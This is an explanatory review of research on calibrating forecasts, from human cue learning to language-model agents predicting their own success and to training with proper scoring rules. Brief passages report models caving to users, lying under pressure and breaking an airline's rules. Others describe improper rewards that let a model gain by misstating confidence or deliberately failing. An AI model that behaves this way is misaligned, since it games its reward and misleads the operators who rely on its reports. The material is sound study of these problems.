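Feedback on calibration can work quickly. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, had people make 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and gave them detailed feedback after each session. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, found that outcome feedback alone had very little effect on how well people forecast football games. Someone who sees only whether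 each forecast came true has to keep their own tally to notice that their 80% forecasts succeed 60% of the time.

### Finding cues that nobody has pointed out

In the experiments described so far, the researcher chose the cues. An agent predicting which of its repairs will succeed has to find the cues itself, as do most people at work. Klayman argued that people may be better at finding new cues than at learning the weights of given ones, and built a task to test this.

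Twelve students watched a screen showing geometric figures that varied in shape, size and pattern. A point moved in a straight line and might stop when it passed close to a figure. The students had to predict whether and where it would stop. Six cues determined the answer, including how close the point came to the figure and whether it was moving left or right. Only two cues, the figure's size and shape, were explicit features of the display, and the students had to think of the other four themselves. The figure's pattern was easy to notice but had no effect.

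The students spent about ten hours on the task over seven days. In half-hour sessions they set up their own screens and watched what happened, and after each session they predicted 16 new cases. Their predictions improved until at least the sixth day. Six of them also wrote daily hints for an imaginary newcomer, which included more of the correct cues as the week went on. The hints almost always gave only a direction, such as "the bigger it is, the sooner it stops", and rarely mentioned how much one cue mattered compared with another. Matching is not very sensitive to exact weights, so this may have made little difference to their predictions.

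This first study was small, and its system contained no randomness. Klayman (1988), in *Cue Discovery in Probabilistic Environments*, followed it with two studies of 36 students in total. The students also used outcome feedback to find unnamed cues, and did so more effectively when they could design their own experiments. The paper suggests that cues may be harder to find when results include random error than when results are unpredictable only because some causes are unknown, although people found cues in both cases.

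By contrast, Hoffman and colleagues had found that experimenting made no difference in the standard task with named cues. The results may differ because an experiment lets the learner change one thing and hold the rest constant, which matters most when the learner doesn't yet know what to look at. An operator can do this with a coding agent by giving it the same repairs twice, for example with and without access to the test data. Ordinary work would rarely produce such a clean comparison.

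Prior knowledge also guides the search for predictive signs. *When Half Right is not Half Bad* (Klayman, 1988) reviews experiments in which people learned more easily when cues had meaningful names, such as "monthly debt" for predicting a credit rating. In some experiments, names helped even when the data contradicted common sense. When the data showed temperature rising with distance north of the equator, some participants invented elaborate theories of the weather to explain it. In other studies, misleading names made a task at least as hard to learn as one with no names.

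### Luck and the meaning of a single result

When a prediction fails, the learner may have the wrong rule, or the right rule and bad luck. *When Half Right is not Half Bad* describes how some people keep a poor rule by dismissing every contrary result as chance, while others drop a good rule because they expect it to work every time. But a rule that is right 70% of the time has an 83% chance of failing at least once in five trials.

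A scoring rule can encourage people to switch strategies needlessly. Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991) point out in *Learning From Feedback* that a score mixes information about the task with information about the learner's performance. A student with a low grade may have written a bad essay or have a strict teacher. In their experiments, people chose a number on each trial and received 500 points minus a penalty that grew with the square of their error. When they missed the right number by 50, they still earned 475 points under a lenient penalty but lost 750 under a harsh one. People performed best with penalties of medium severity. The researchers' explanation is that very lenient scores hardly distinguish good choices from bad ones, while very harsh ones make people keep changing strategy. Paying people for good scores improved performance under lenient penalties but not harsh ones.

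People also interpret successes and failures differently. In *Blaming luck, claiming skill* (Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), participants had 0.8 seconds to hit a cartoon mole on a touchscreen. In some periods a hit succeeded only if it landed close enough to the mole's centre, and in others success was random. The periods changed without warning. After each hit, participants said which kind of period they were in, and they were right 65% of the time.

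Among the 51 people whose data the researchers analysed in detail, a success made them more likely to say that skill determined the results, and a failure made them more likely to say that the results were random. Yet hits succeeded almost as often in random periods (50%) as in skill periods (56%), so success alone was very weak evidence of skill. A well-placed hit that failed or a badly placed hit that succeeded was a much better clue, because either result suggested a random period. Using a model, the researchers attributed the bias partly to people's distorted sense of their own accuracy and partly to the greater weight they gave to successes.

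If people trust successes too readily, lucky successes may mislead them more than unlucky failures do. Chen, Jeong and Rigolizzo (2026), in *Learning in a noisy world*, plan to test this with two experiments of 800 people each, but so far they have only surveyed people's beliefs. In one survey, 45% of people thought that failing despite a good strategy was more common than succeeding despite a bad one, and 36% thought the opposite. In another, 412 people read the same message from a buyer asking for a discount. Those told it had worked rated it more informative about how to negotiate than those told it had failed (3.46 against 2.71 on a five-point scale).

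This bias would distort an agent's prediction of its own success by an amount we can calculate. If an agent succeeds on 60% of its tasks, counts every success, and dismisses half of its failures as bad luck, it will estimate its success rate at 75%.

### What carries over to machines

Several of these limits come from human memory and attention, so a program need not have them. It can store every result, count successes and failures equally, and apply the same weights each time. In Castellan's task, a program that always followed the useful cue would have been right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for the students. A language model that is given past results in its instructions may not work this way, because it can also miss some results or weigh them wrongly.

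Consistency alone can improve predictions considerably. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated that average achievement would rise from 0.55 to 0.64 if each person's fitted weights replaced the person. Fitting those weights requires only the person's past predictions and the cues, not outcomes. But the calculated gain was 0.11 for novices and only 0.01 for experts. C was larger for experts (0.17, against 0.03 for novices), so the experts were probably using information missing from the researchers' cues, which the fitted weights would have ignored.

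An operator can also reduce inconsistency by asking an agent for the same forecast several times and averaging the answers. In the earlier example, averaging four forecasts would raise achievement from 0.43 to about 0.51 if the agent's random variations were independent.

Machines can also have difficulty with curves. After 200 trials of the Hoffman task, a regression that allowed for sine curves would come very close to the attainable 0.94. A regression restricted to straight lines could do badly however many trials it had, because it could not represent the rule. More flexible programs can represent it, but they may also learn the noise. Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026), in *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback-truth gap*, argue that any learner that absorbs feedback faster than it can work out the structure of a task will favour the feedback over the truth. They tested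 this on people and on 2,700 training runs of neural networks with partly wrong labels.

The available cues set the same ceiling for people and machines, and only new information can change it, as with the Brier scores in earlier sections. Suppose the operator adds a third cue to the two in the repair example, such as how busy the test server is, and this cue is uncorrelated with the other two but has a correlation of 0.5 with the hours a repair takes. The ceiling rises from 0.6 to 0.78. A consistent agent that weighted the three cues imperfectly, with G at 0.9, would reach 0.70, which is more than it could reach with perfect weights on two.

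## Showing a language model its own track record

An operator can give a language model outcome feedback by putting past forecasts and their results in the prompt, either directly or through a program that copies relevant entries from a store. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the feedback works only while the text is in the prompt. In principle, this method can correct more than recalibration can. A recalibration rule uses only the stated number, but a model given twenty old bug reports with their verdicts might detect that most of the failures involved the database.

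### Nine contracts in a row

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this with simulated paid work. Each model played a software contractor and received nine offers, one at a time, to solve a short Python problem. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told whether the code passed. This history stayed in the prompt for later offers, and the instructions described accepting a contract and failing as a sign of overconfidence.

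The researchers took the problems from two pools, 271 that every model had solved in earlier tests and 193 that every model had failed. Nine offers from two pools can come in 512 different orders, and each model went through all of them. At every position half of the contracts were therefore solvable, whatever had come before. The average profit per contract is

0.5 × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted).

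A model that accepts everything breaks even, as does one that declines everything. A perfect forecaster earns 50 cents per contract.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline offers, accepting about half of them by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end than at the start. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost nothing. But every model still gave an average forecast above 50% at the ninth contract. Discrimination improved slightly for most models, did not improve for Sonnet 3.5, and got worse for several smaller ones.

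A model can increase its profit without getting better at distinguishing solvable problems from unsolvable ones, by making better use of the ability it already has. Suppose it accepts 95% of solvable contracts and 90% of unsolvable ones, and earns 2.5 cents per contract. If it ranks the problems the same way but requires a higher forecast before accepting, it might accept 65% of the solvable contracts and 35% of the unsolvable ones, and earn 15 cents per contract.

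The models' decisions changed more than their forecasts did. Barkan and colleagues used each model's choices to infer how high its forecast of success had to be before it would accept a contract. A contractor who cares only about average profit should accept any contract with a forecast above 50%, but all the models were risk-averse and required more. A threshold of 80%, for example, treats losing a dollar as four times as bad as gaining one is good. If many forecasts lie just above the threshold, a small fall in confidence leads to many refusals. An operator who sees an agent turn down risky work more often therefore shouldn't conclude that its forecasts have become accurate.

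Eight results are also not much evidence. Suppose a forecaster starts at 85% and gives that figure the same weight as eight results. After four successes and four failures, it should forecast 67.5%, which is still well above the true success rate. A model that declined contracts had even fewer results to go on, because declined contracts produced none. Some remaining overconfidence is therefore reasonable, although GPT-4.1's almost unchanged forecasts are harder to justify. The researchers had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning, since a model could otherwise have solved the problem before giving its forecast. The newest models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now about a year old.

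In another experiment, ten model configurations worked on 499 repairs to real software projects, with up to 70 tool calls for each. After every call, the model estimated its chance of success. It received no verdicts during the work, but it could see error messages and the output of any tests it ran. All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models got to know each task. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, so AUROC improved at first and later fell below its starting value. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten configurations distinguished successes from failures significantly better after finishing than after the first call, and models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

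Kaddour and colleagues found that forecasts fell during the work, but their forecaster was a separate agent that watched the attempt. Watching the work did not reliably replace a record of verdicts in either study.

### Reading a history of one's own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar gave models a much richer record. One of their tests measured how often a model gives in when a user disputes a correct exam answer, with separate rates for subjects such as law and physics. They then showed the model its own rates for some subjects and had it predict its rates for others. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, so a high score requires predicting which subjects the model gives in on most.

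| Information given | Correlation when the model predicts itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 when the question is about AI agents in general |
| Its measured rates in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28 when Claude Sonnet 4 reads the same rates |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 when the question is about AI agents in general |

The history helped the models, but it helped an outside reader, Sonnet 4, more. A large part of the gap came from one evaluation, on lying under pressure, where Sonnet 4 reached 0.66 and the models themselves 0.21. Sonnet 4 may also be better at reading tables of rates. To account for this, the researchers had six models read their own and each other's histories. The average correlation was 0.24 for a model's own history and 0.25 for another's, so the models had no special ability to interpret their own records.

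The comparisons in the last column control for another possibility, that a model predicts its own behaviour fairly well only because it knows how AI systems usually behave. Accuracy did not fall when the questions were about agents in general instead of the model itself. The average of what other models said about themselves after seeing the exact questions predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than the model's own answers did. The other models' measured behaviour predicted it better still (0.53).

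Noisy measurement can also lower correlations, but it explains only a small part of the failure. Suppose a model gives in at an average rate of 30%, and its true rate varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 points. If researchers test 20 questions per subject, sampling error adds about as much variation. Half of the variance in the measured rates is noise, and even a forecaster who knew every true rate would reach a correlation of only 0.71. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this noise ceiling for each model and evaluation, and dropped cases where it was below 0.71. In the remaining cases, models that read their own history typically reached 23% of the ceiling, and Sonnet 4 reached 34%.

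Some behaviour also varies little in ways specific to one model, which leaves a model little to know about itself in particular. If other models' average behaviour has a correlation *r* with a model's rates, and the ceiling is *c*, the share of reliable variation specific to that model is about 1 − (r/c)². This share was only 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions, because models mostly do worse on the same subjects. It was about 0.97 for whether a model acting as an airline's agent broke the airline's rules, so poor self-prediction is much stronger evidence of missing self-knowledge there than on exam questions.

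The researchers also tried putting the record into the weights by training four models on how often they answered yes to various kinds of question. They then asked the models to predict their own bias towards yes. The predictions improved, but the training also changed the bias. For Gemma 4 31B the change was small, and the correlation between predicted and actual bias rose from 0.76 to about 0.95, whether the researchers compared its predictions with its old or new behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B's behaviour changed about five times as much, and its scores against the old and new behaviour differed by 0.20. The gains did not carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

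### Learning from many models' histories

In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2026, first released in September 2025), Xiao, Patil and colleagues tested whether a model is the best predictor of its own correctness. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on graded answers to predict whether each model would be right. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions.

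| Whose answers | Who predicts | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |

Qwen, which scored higher on the exam, predicted both models' results better than Llama did. On average, the models predicted their own results better than each other's by 0.01 without the answer, and worse by 0.02 with it. The paper's main comparison uses the percentage of correct predictions, which is less informative here. Without the answers, Llama predicted its own results correctly 77.6% of the time and Qwen predicted Llama's correctly 78.2% of the time, but Llama answered about 78% of questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have done as well.

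Training could have hidden some of the models' earlier self-knowledge, so the researchers repeated the test on five smaller models without training them. Again, the stronger judge did better than the model that had written the answers. Mistral 7B's judgments of its own answers had an AUROC of 0.63, while Qwen3 8B's judgments of the same answers reached 0.84.

A predictor that is separate from the model it predicts can learn from many models at once. Xiao and colleagues trained one Qwen3 8B on the graded answers of eight models and compared it with eight copies that each learned from one model's record. The shared predictor had a higher AUROC for all eight models, averaging 0.866 against 0.825. For Phi-3-mini, whose answers it wasn't trained on, it reached 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers.

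Much of this skill is recognising a wrong answer, whichever model wrote it. In a version of the predictor that saw the question and the chosen option, removing the answering model's name lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. But other models' histories also helped when the predictor saw only the question. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC in that case was 0.781 with all eight histories and 0.735 with only its own. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, so other models' failures help predict its own.

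These predictors learned by training. The researchers also tried a method that doesn't change the predictor's weights. A program finds the five most similar past cases and puts them in the prompt with their grades. The table shows expected calibration error on the exam.

| | Without past cases | With five past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B judging Gemma 3 27B | 0.166 | 0.119 |
| Qwen3 32B judging Llama 3.1 8B | 0.161 | 0.103 |
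| Qwen3 8B judging Gemma 3 27B | 0.160 | 0.155 |
| Qwen3 8B judging Llama 3.1 8B | 0.160 | 0.166 |

The larger model also discriminated better with the examples, while the smaller one did slightly worse. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a model needs some basic ability before it can use past cases. Its ability to use them seems to depend on the material, because on trivia questions the same examples reduced the smaller model's calibration error by one or two points and improved its discrimination. Examples also make each forecast slower. The larger model took about 2.6 seconds per answer with them, compared with an eighth of a second for the small trained predictor.

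The shared predictor's ranking carried over to new material better than its confidence did. After training on the exam, it had an AUROC of 0.896 on trivia questions, as good as a predictor trained on trivia, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the trivia-trained predictor. Recalibrating it with 5% of the trivia data, about 700 graded answers, cut the error to 0.031. An operator who moves an agent to a new kind of work may therefore be able to keep the predictor's ranking and recalibrate only its confidence.

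### A memory of judgments and consequences

*Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a record of individual steps, because a final verdict on a task gives little information about which step was at fault. Before an agent clicks a button or runs a command, a critic (a separate call to the same language model) estimates the chance that the action will advance the task. After the task, the model rereads the whole run five times and labels each action productive or unproductive by majority vote.

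The program then stores the task, the situation, the action, what happened next, the label and the critic's original forecast. Before a later action, it retrieves the two most similar productive records and the two most similar unproductive ones for the critic to read. The old forecasts show the critic where it was overconfident.

On Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks, the memory reduced GPT-5.4's calibration error from 0.318 to 0.176 and raised its AUROC from 0.672 to 0.704. The memory started empty, and its advantage grew as it filled over 150 tasks. When the critic saw only productive examples and no failures, its calibration error was 0.241, higher than the 0.218 it had with randomly chosen records. Removing the old forecasts also made calibration worse.

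Even so, simply counting successes would have corrected the average forecast better. Only about 19% of actions counted as correct on this benchmark, which compares each action with a recorded reference. A forecaster that always said 19% would have a Brier score of about 0.16, while the critic with its memory scored 0.21. One likely reason is that the program always retrieves equal numbers of productive and unproductive records, which don't reflect how rare success is. An operator could add the base rate to the prompt or recalibrate the critic's forecasts afterwards.

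The memory is more useful for choosing which actions to check. When Zeng and colleagues set aside the half of the actions with the lowest forecasts, 29% of the rest were correct. The figure was 23% with a critic that reasoned step by step but had no memory.

The labels come from the same model that chose the actions, so they could repeat its mistakes. To check this, the researchers replaced them with the benchmark's own labels. Calibration error on Mind2Web fell further, from 0.176 to 0.169, so the model's labels had provided 95% of the improvement achieved with the benchmark's labels. On a set of smartphone tasks, they provided 61%. A model evidently judges a run better after seeing how it turned out than beforehand, but an operator who has ground-truth labels should store those instead.

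### The case for introspection

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about models' self-knowledge in *Looking Inward*. They trained models to predict features of their own replies, such as the second word, without writing the reply first. A model trained this way predicted its own replies better than a second model trained on records of those replies, even when the second model was generally more capable. If the record were the only source of information, the first model should have had no advantage. The effect appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

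Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training on four models and also found large gains. Llama 3.3 70B went from 46% to 74% correct on new prompts. But when they asked the same trained model how often it behaved in certain ways across many situations, the correlation between its answers and its measured behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They argue that a second model trained on a limited sample of replies is a weak baseline, and that the average behaviour of many models is harder to beat.

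The two results are compatible if models can predict a single reply but not their general habits. When a model reads a prompt, it already does some of the computation that will produce its reply, and training may teach it to report part of that computation. But no single computation contains a rate over hundreds of situations. The researchers did not test this hypothesis by examining the models' internal activity. After they removed what other models' behaviour could predict, a model's forecasts from the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with its behaviour, which could reflect some self-knowledge or just skilful reading of the questions.

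Whether a coding agent's work passes review depends on hundreds of later replies and on other people's decisions, so predicting it seems more like predicting a habit than a single reply. Introspection may help more just before a particular step, but even then the exam experiments give no reason to prefer a model's assessment of its own answer to a stronger model's.

### Who should keep the record

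An operator should keep the record outside the agent, in an ordinary database, and have a program do the counting, because several models in the contract experiment hardly changed their forecasts after reading a run of failures. The program can give the agent the base rate and a few similar cases, then recalibrate the agent's forecast.

A language model can read the new case, which can reveal details that a table of past rates can't, such as a bug report that contradicts itself or a proposed fix that resembles one that failed last month. A stronger model can do this reading in place of the agent doing the work if it receives the same files and messages, although this adds the cost of a second model.

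A separate forecaster also avoids a bias in models' predictions about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 points lower on average when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. An operator with only one model can at least phrase the question in the third person.

Records from other models are most useful when an agent has no history of its own. They work well for identifying which tasks are hard. On the exam, a given model's accuracy by subject had a correlation of 0.83 with the other models' average. The corresponding correlation for breaking the airline's rules was −0.09, though the comparison covered only seven kinds of request or task. An operator who wants to know whether a new agent will follow company policy therefore has to test that agent.

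## Training a model's stated confidence on final outcomes

A developer who can change a model's weights can train it on its own forecasts and their results, instead of showing it its track record in the prompt. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program gives each of the model's outputs a numerical reward and adjusts the weights to make outputs with high rewards more likely. Most of this training rewards only success, so a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model stated 30% or 99% confidence. To improve the forecasts, the developer has to reward their accuracy too.

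### Rewarding honest probabilities

Suppose an agent states a confidence *c*, and *Y* is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. The developer can use the reward

1 − (c − Y)²,

which is one minus the squared error in the Brier score. If the true chance of success is *p*, the average reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

Only the last term depends on the forecast, so the agent gets the highest average score by stating *p*. If its true chance is 30%, it scores 0.79 on average by stating 30% and 0.43 by stating 90%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no forecast scores higher on average than the honest one.

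Some reasonable-looking rewards are not proper, meaning that an agent can get a higher average reward by misstating its confidence. One example is 1 − |c − Y|, where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it fails. An agent with a 30% chance of completing a task gets an average reward of 0.58 by stating 30% but 0.70 by stating 0%. It does best by stating 0% for every task it will probably fail and 100% for every task it will probably complete.

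### Scoring single answers

A model that answers questions chooses its answer as well as its confidence, which creates a loophole. If the reward depends only on the squared error, the model can give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0%, and receive the full reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed the loophole by also rewarding correctness. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

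reward = Y − (c − Y)².

When a model accurately states the probability p that its answer is correct, its average reward is p². A deliberately wrong answer earns 0 and an answer with a 50% chance of being correct earns 0.25 on average, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating that probability accurately.

Some proper scoring rules still let a model gain by failing on purpose. The logarithmic score, for example, has no limit on its penalty for a confident mistake. If a developer adds that score to the reward for correctness, a model that has a 50% chance of being correct and reports it honestly earns 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It would earn 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence. Failing on purpose earns more whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. Damani and colleagues prove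 that a proper rule with bounded scores avoids this problem if correctness has enough weight.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training, and with a second model trained on graded answers to judge the ordinarily trained model's work.

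| | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, judged by a second model | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 63% | 63% | 62% |
| ECE | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Brier score | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| ECE on six other question sets | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| AUROC on six other question sets | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The ordinary model's scores on the training task are what it would get by stating 100% confidence every time. Most of RLCR's gain in Brier score comes from lowering the stated confidence, since always stating 62% would score about 0.24. RLCR also improved discrimination, although the second model discriminated better in a separate experiment on mathematics (0.78 against 0.67).

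The RLCR model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Its calibration error was 0.03 with the analysis and 0.09 without it. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

### How the training method can undo the reward

The training method can distort a proper reward, so using one does not guarantee honest forecasts. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, has a model respond to the same prompt several times and reinforces the responses that earn more than the group's average reward. The standard version also divides each response's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that this division makes forecasts of chance events overconfident.

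Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model's forecasts cluster around 70%. If the event happens, a forecast one point higher earns about 0.006 more under the squared-error reward. If it doesn't, the same forecast earns about 0.014 less. Since the event happens 70% of the time, the gains and losses cancel out on average and the forecasts stay where they are. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, however, makes the gain and the loss equally large. Training then raises the forecasts more often than it lowers them, because the event usually happens, and they climb towards 100%.

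In a simulation by Bereket and Leskovec with 20 kinds of event, GRPO with the logarithmic score drove forecasts to 99% for events with a chance above one half and to 1% for the others. They also trained a small language model to predict whether disrupting a given gene would have a strong effect on a cell. Calibration error was 0.29 when GRPO divided by the standard deviation of each group's rewards and 0.04 when it didn't. Accuracy hardly differed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

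### Scoring every step against the final result

An agent may take dozens of steps, and a forecast of success at each one could help an operator decide when to intervene. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026), Ashutosh Hathidara trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulated home, with up to 30 steps per attempt. At each step, the agent chose an action and stated the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. The reward scored every forecast against the final result. Judging each step individually would have been harder because many different routes can complete the same task.

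During training, the agent attempted each task six times. The method compared each attempt's reward with the average reward for the six attempts, without dividing by the standard deviation. Hathidara tested four versions of the squared-error reward, which differed in how they weighted successes and failures and in a small extra term that discouraged extreme or uniform forecasts. The ranges below cover all four versions.

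| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 20% | 19–20% |
| Average forecast | 48% | 8–16% |
| ECE | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.04–0.05 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |

Much of the gain in calibration came from learning the base rate. Failed attempts last longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that stated 5.7% every time would have had a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.054, while the trained agents had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054. Learning the base rate can't explain the higher AUROC, because a constant forecast has an AUROC of 0.5. A control agent that Hathidara rewarded only for completing tasks and writing its forecasts in the right format reached an AUROC of 0.708, a change small enough to be due to chance.

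AUROC can rise for several reasons, however. The agent may recognise easy tasks, notice that an attempt is going well, or simply reflect how long the attempt has lasted. Over all steps, a rule that gave lower forecasts at later steps, and knew nothing else, would have beaten every trained agent. Over the first three steps, the same rule is no better than guessing. Hathidara therefore concentrated on the early steps and used three further tests:

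- Between tasks: each forecast is replaced by the average for its task, so only differences between tasks count.
- Within a task: successful attempts are compared only with failed attempts at the same task.
- At equal depth: the comparison is also limited to the same step number.

| AUROC | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
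| Within a task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Within a task at equal depth, all steps | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |
| All comparisons, first step only | 0.562 | 0.642–0.700 |

Training mainly taught the agent to predict which tasks it would fail. It did not detectably improve the agent's ability to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task, but the evidence on this is limited because only 15 to 20 of the 128 test tasks had both successful and failed attempts. Only one of the four rewards produced a statistically significant improvement in predicting which tasks the agent would fail.

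The trained agent also recognised difficult tasks sooner. In a check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent stated exactly 50% confidence at the first step of every task, and began to distinguish harder tasks from easier ones only after seeing the result of an action. The trained agent could distinguish them to some extent at the first step.

Recognizing likely outcomes earlier does not always change what an operator should do. If the operator ran only the half of the tasks with the highest early forecasts, about 36% of attempts would succeed with the untrained agent and 35% or 36% with the trained ones. The benefit was clearer for individual steps. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest forecasts, 49% led to success before training and between 56% and 66% did afterwards.

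### Why the agent learned about tasks

Groups in which all six attempts have the same result help explain this pattern. Suppose all six fail, and at the first step the model states a 60% chance of success in three attempts and 20% in the other three. The squared-error reward is 0.64 for the higher forecasts and 0.96 for the lower ones. The lower forecasts score above the group average of 0.80, so training makes them more likely on this task. The same happens at every later step. If all six attempts had succeeded, training would have raised the forecasts instead.

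A group of attempts that all have the same result contains a lesson about the task but doesn't show what separates good attempts from bad ones. An agent with a 20% success rate on a task will fail six times in a row about 26% of the time, so these groups are common even though Hathidara chose training tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

A group with both successes and failures does contain the contrast, but it is hard to use early on. All six attempts start from the same text, so if three succeed and three fail, the best forecast before the first action is 50% for every attempt. The agent's forecasts can improve only once its actions, or the observations that follow, differ between attempts.

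In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the agent improved slightly within tasks. AUROC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps and by 0.27 at the first step, but there was no gain when measured over the whole attempt. Training also made the agent more likely to state a readable number, and Hathidara counted missing numbers as 50%. A comparison with an agent rewarded for the format could not separate the effect of stating more readable numbers from better forecasting. Each live result comes from a single training run of a small model, so other runs might differ.

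### Training compared with recalibration

Recalibration could also have corrected the ALFWorld agent's forecasts for its base rate, so the stronger reason to train is to improve discrimination. *DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared training with recalibration on agents that search Wikipedia before answering questions. The recalibrated agent in the table used temperature scaling, a method similar to Platt scaling that adjusts a single number. The figures are averages over eight sets of questions.

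| | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, recalibrated | RLCR | DualStake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37% | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| ECE | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Brier score | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

The recalibrated agent had the lowest calibration error, but its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score was about the same as if it had always stated 50%. The trained agents distinguished them much better, but their probabilities were still miscalibrated. Always stating the agent's success rate on each set of questions would give a Brier score of about 0.21, slightly better than DualStake's. An operator should therefore still recalibrate a trained agent against recent results.

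DualStake's reward also shows that a reward can produce good rankings without rewarding honest probabilities. The agent stakes its stated confidence on its answer, winning that amount if the answer is right and losing it if the answer is wrong. An agent with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.12 on average by stating 30% and 0.04 by stating 10%, the lowest stake that counts. For a given answer, this creates the same incentive as the improper reward 1 − |c − Y|.

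Hathidara also tried that reward when training an agent on recorded attempts at online shopping. Six different rewards, three of them proper, gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, and none was clearly best. Training without any reward for the forecast gave 0.56. If an operator plans to recalibrate anyway, the choice of rule may matter less than scoring the forecasts at all, but a proper rule is safer if people will act directly on the stated numbers.

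### Judging work after seeing the results

Agents also judge their work after running it, when they can see error messages and output. Zhu (2026), in *Closing the Reflection Gap*, studied this with agents that write database queries. The agent ran its query, read the output, and marked its answer as correct or wrong before learning whether it was right. One 7-billion-parameter model was underconfident. Of the answers it marked wrong, 54% were right. Ordinary training on the final result lowered that share only to 44%.

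Zhu attributes the failure to how ordinary training assigns rewards. When an attempt fails, training discourages everything the agent did in it, including honestly marking its answer as wrong. If the agent marks a correct answer as wrong, training encourages that mistake because the attempt succeeded. A failed attempt earns the same low reward whether the agent marks its answer as correct or wrong, so the reward does not encourage honesty.

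Zhu's method, RefGRPO, adds a bonus of 0.1 when the agent's mark matches the true result. A failed attempt now receives 0.1 if the agent marked it as a failure, and nothing if the agent marked it as a success. The bonus needs no extra labels, because training already checks each result. Zhu removed the bonus for the last third of training to focus the agent on the task.

| | Before training | Ordinary training | RefGRPO |
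|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68.7% | 75.1% | 76.5% |
| Answers marked wrong that were right | 54.3% | 44.4% | 7.7% |
| Answers marked correct that were wrong | 25.0% | 22.8% | 22.4% |
| Marks that matched the result | 73.1% | 76.2% | 77.8% |

The agent stopped rejecting good answers but still accepted most of the bad ones. Its judgments matched the result 77.8% of the time, compared with 76.5% if it had marked every answer correct. These averages imply that it rejected only one or two answers in every hundred, although more than 20 were wrong. An operator could trust its rejections but could not treat an acceptance as evidence that the answer was right. Zhu trained models of up to 7 billion parameters and used only yes-or-no judgments, so larger models or graded confidence might give different results.

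### Learning from comparisons

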